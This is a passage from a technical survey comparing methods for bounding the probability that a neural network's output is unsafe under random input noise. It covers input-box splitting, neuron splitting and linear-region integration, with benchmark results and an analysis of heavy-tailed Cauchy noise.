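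As an example, suppose outputs above 50 are unsafe for the earlier network, 0.1x + 5·ReLU(x − 10). Splits at 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 are enough to prove that every input up to 16 is safe and every input above 32 is unsafe. The failure probability is therefore between P(X > 32) and P(X > 16), or 0.99% and 1.99%. Four more splits, at 24, 20, 18 and 19, narrow the range to 1.59% to 1.67%, which contains the true value of 1.62%.

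Boetius and colleagues prove that both bounds are valid at every step if the output limits are valid. They also prove that the bounds converge to the true probability if the output has zero probability of falling exactly on the safety boundary. The convergence proof does not cover the splitting rule that performed best in their tests. Their implementation also does not account for rounding errors.

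PV needs a formula for the probability of a box. For independent Cauchy inputs, the formula is a product of differences between arctangents. For correlated Gaussian noise, Boetius and colleagues put a linear layer before the network to mix independent inputs. The same method would work for two hydrophones that record the same shrimp snap, if the snap and each hydrophone's own noise are independent Cauchy variables.

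The tests used uniform inputs, independent inputs and Bayesian networks, which describe dependent variables through conditional probabilities. On tiny neural networks with two or three inputs, most of them unbounded, PV took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for an earlier verifier on the same problems.

A harder test used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for crewless aircraft. The system has 45 networks with five inputs each. For one of these networks, PV bounded the rate of unsafe outputs between 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, and between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. An exact method took almost nine hours to find the true rate of 1.43%. On a census benchmark, PV solved the seven-input version in under 30 minutes but did not finish the eight-input version within an hour.

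The number of boxes needed depends much more on the number of inputs than on the tail. Dividing the range of each of d inputs into n intervals of equal probability gives nᵈ boxes. If the output only rises or only falls as each input increases, the safety boundary crosses at most about d·nᵈ⁻¹ of them. These boxes remain undecided, and their total probability is at most d/n, for Gaussian and Cauchy inputs alike. Reducing this bound to 1% leaves up to 400 undecided boxes with two inputs and up to about 300 billion with five.

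### Choosing the splits with a regression tree

Li and colleagues' probabilistic-hull method is designed to split the input space near the safety boundary. They run the network on sample points from the most probable undecided box and keep mainly the points whose outputs are close to the boundary. They then fit a regression tree to these points, and the tree cuts the box where the outputs differ most. Each leaf becomes a new box, or "hull", and they use CROWN to check whether it is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The samples only guide the cuts, so a poor sample can slow the method down but cannot invalidate its bounds.

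All the tests used Gaussian inputs. On nine ACAS Xu networks, the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the safety probability ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points. ProbStar, a competing verifier for ReLU networks, left gaps of 4.6 to 12.0 points. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the new method's gaps ranged from 8 to 65 points, and a 65-point gap is of little use.

Li and colleagues also report that basic branch and bound exceeded the two-hour limit on all nine ACAS Xu networks. But their baseline always halves the longest side of a box, while Boetius and colleagues' tests used a rule that estimates which split will tighten the bounds most. When Wang and Tsiotras ran PV itself on ACAS Xu, it settled 92% of the problems in an average of 15 seconds. Those problems were easier because they only required deciding whether the safety probability was at least 95%.

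### Splitting on neurons

Wang and Tsiotras, who criticised the characteristic-function verifier for assuming independence, propose BaB-prob, which splits on neurons. Each split creates one branch where a chosen neuron is on and another where it is off. Linear bounds turn these conditions into linear inequalities on the input, so the probability of a safe output on a branch lies between the probabilities of two flat-sided regions. Once a branch fixes every neuron, the output is exactly linear in the input and the two probabilities are equal. The process must end because a network has finitely many neurons. Wang and Tsiotras prove the method sound and complete for ReLU networks.

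BaB-prob's implementation gives a weaker guarantee than its theorem. Wang and Tsiotras estimate each region's probability from 100,000 random samples, so a certificate holds only with some confidence, above 99.99% in nearly all cases. But running the network on 100,000 random inputs would, at the same confidence, give a lower bound on the probability of a safe output that is within 0.7 percentage points of the observed share of safe outputs. In most cases, that would be enough to decide whether the probability meets a 95% threshold, without splitting the input space. BaB-prob would have a clear advantage only if it computed the regions' probabilities exactly.

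For the tests, Wang and Tsiotras cut off Gaussian noise outside a ball containing 99.7% of it. A certified probability of 95% therefore guarantees only 94.7% for the original noise. The table shows the share of problems that each method settled within two minutes, with the better of two versions shown for BaB-prob.

| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% |
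| Digits, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| Text classifiers | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |

Splitting on neurons is clearly better with many inputs, and splitting the input space is better for ACAS Xu. But the noise in the digit tests was very small, with a standard deviation of about 0.0007 per pixel for a ball of radius 0.02. Noise this small leaves many neurons always on or always off, and BaB-prob does not need to split on those.

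### Bounds on the whole output distribution

*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) shows how to bound the probability that a network's output is at most y, for any y. The method lists the regions where a ReLU network is linear and keeps the part of each where the output is at most y. It cuts these parts into simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents) and integrates the noise density over each one.

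If the density is a polynomial on each piece, the method gives the exact distribution function. For other densities, it integrates simple functions that lie just above and just below the true density. For activation functions such as tanh, it encloses the network between two ReLU networks. The resulting bounds are proven to be valid and to converge to the true distribution function as the pieces shrink.

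The number of linear regions can grow as the layer width raised to the number of inputs times the number of layers, so Kofnov and colleagues tested only small networks, with one to three noisy inputs. The noise was Beta, Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians. When they compared their bounds with sampling estimates, the average gap between the bounds ranged from 0.008 to 7.6 percentage points across the data sets. Estimates from 100 million random samples often fell outside the bounds, and they attribute this to random error where the bounds are nearly equal.

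Their theorems require a bounded input region, which excludes raw Cauchy noise. But a sensor that saturates satisfies this requirement after a change of variable. If U is uniform between 0 and 1, the clipped reading is

clip(x₀ + γ tan(π(U − 1/2)))

Clipped Cauchy noise is a continuous function of U, which is distributed uniformly on a bounded interval. The function never decreases, so it meets Kofnov and colleagues' conditions for an activation function. Their bounds should therefore apply to this noise, although they did not test this case.

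Another option is a *probability box*, which stores lower and upper limits on a distribution function and also needs no moments. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) reports that a recent verifier of this type gives guaranteed but conservative bounds for ReLU networks.

None of the four main methods has a published test on Cauchy noise:

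| Method | What it divides | Noise in the tests | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boetius and colleagues (PV) | Input boxes | Uniform, independent, Bayesian networks | 1 to 8 |
| Li and colleagues (hulls) | Input boxes | Gaussian | 5 and 9 |
| Wang and Tsiotras (BaB-prob) | Neuron states | Truncated Gaussian | 2 to 3,072 |
| Kofnov and colleagues | Linear regions | Beta, Gaussian, Gaussian mixtures | 1 to 3 |

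### What a bounded box costs

Of these methods, only PV accepts an unbounded input region. Boetius and colleagues explicitly allow unbounded inputs, although Wang and Tsiotras describe PV as assuming bounded ones. The other three methods must first truncate the noise to a box. The table shows how far the box must extend on each side, in standard deviations for Gaussian noise and in units of γ for Cauchy noise.

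| Independent inputs | Probability outside the box | Gaussian | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 4.4 | 63,700 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3.7 | 3,180 |
| 784 | 1% | 4.4 | 49,700 |

If the 784 pixels are not independent, adding up their separate probabilities still gives a valid box, with a half-width of about 49,900.

Truncation itself is harmless if the verifier counts the lost probability as unsafe. The difficulty is that linear bounds become very loose over a large box. Suppose a neuron's input z can lie anywhere between −l and u. The lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU on this interval runs from 0 at z = −l to u at z = u. At z = 0 the ReLU is zero, but the line is at

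lu/(l + u)

When l = u, this error is u/2, so it grows in proportion to the width of the box. The error is largest at z = 0, close to where most of the probability lies.

For example, suppose a neuron adds 784 pixels, each with a weight of 1/28. With Gaussian noise, its input has a standard deviation of 1 and the line is up to 61 too high. With Cauchy noise, its input has a scale of 28 and the line is up to about 700,000 too high. Later layers add to these errors. Repeated splitting removes the errors, but splitting 784 inputs is infeasible. BaB-prob would have to split on nearly all the neurons, because almost every one can switch on or off over a box this large.

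Saturation helps because it keeps an 8-bit pixel within 255 grey levels of its true value. If γ = 5 grey levels, the box extends at most 51γ in either direction instead of 49,700γ, and no probability falls outside it.

### Half-spaces and unbounded cells

Two other ideas could reduce the drawback of a very wide sensor range. Both are inferences from the formulas, and none of these papers tests them on Cauchy noise.

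The first is to use half-spaces. For independent Cauchy inputs, the probability that a single linear inequality holds can be computed with one arctangent, without truncation. For the earlier network 2X₁ − X₂, one half-space gives the exact failure probability of 25%, whereas boxes can only approximate the sloping boundary with a staircase.

A branch in BaB-prob usually has several inequalities, and their joint probability has no such simple formula. Adding up the probabilities that each one fails gives a rigorous bound, but it is loose unless every failure is rare. The formula for a single inequality is probably most useful when a few half-spaces cover the unsafe region, because adding up their probabilities would give a sound upper bound on the failure probability without sampling.

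The second idea is to keep the outermost cells unbounded. If every neuron stays on or stays off throughout a cell, the output is linear there and the linear bounds are exact, even if the cell extends to infinity. For example, both neurons in the saturating network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) are on for x ≥ 2, so linear bounds give x − (x − 1) = 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately and subtracts one infinite interval from another, so its bounds on the output are infinite. Linear bounds still need care in software, because the final step multiplies a slope of zero by an infinite limit, and standard floating-point arithmetic returns NaN (not a number) for that product.

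Unbounded cells work best when there are only a few inputs. For an image with 784 independent pixels, a verifier could put every case where exactly one pixel has an enormous value into its own unbounded cell. This would lower the limit for the remaining pixels from 49,700γ to about 3,400γ for the same 1% loss, which is still far too large for useful linear bounds.
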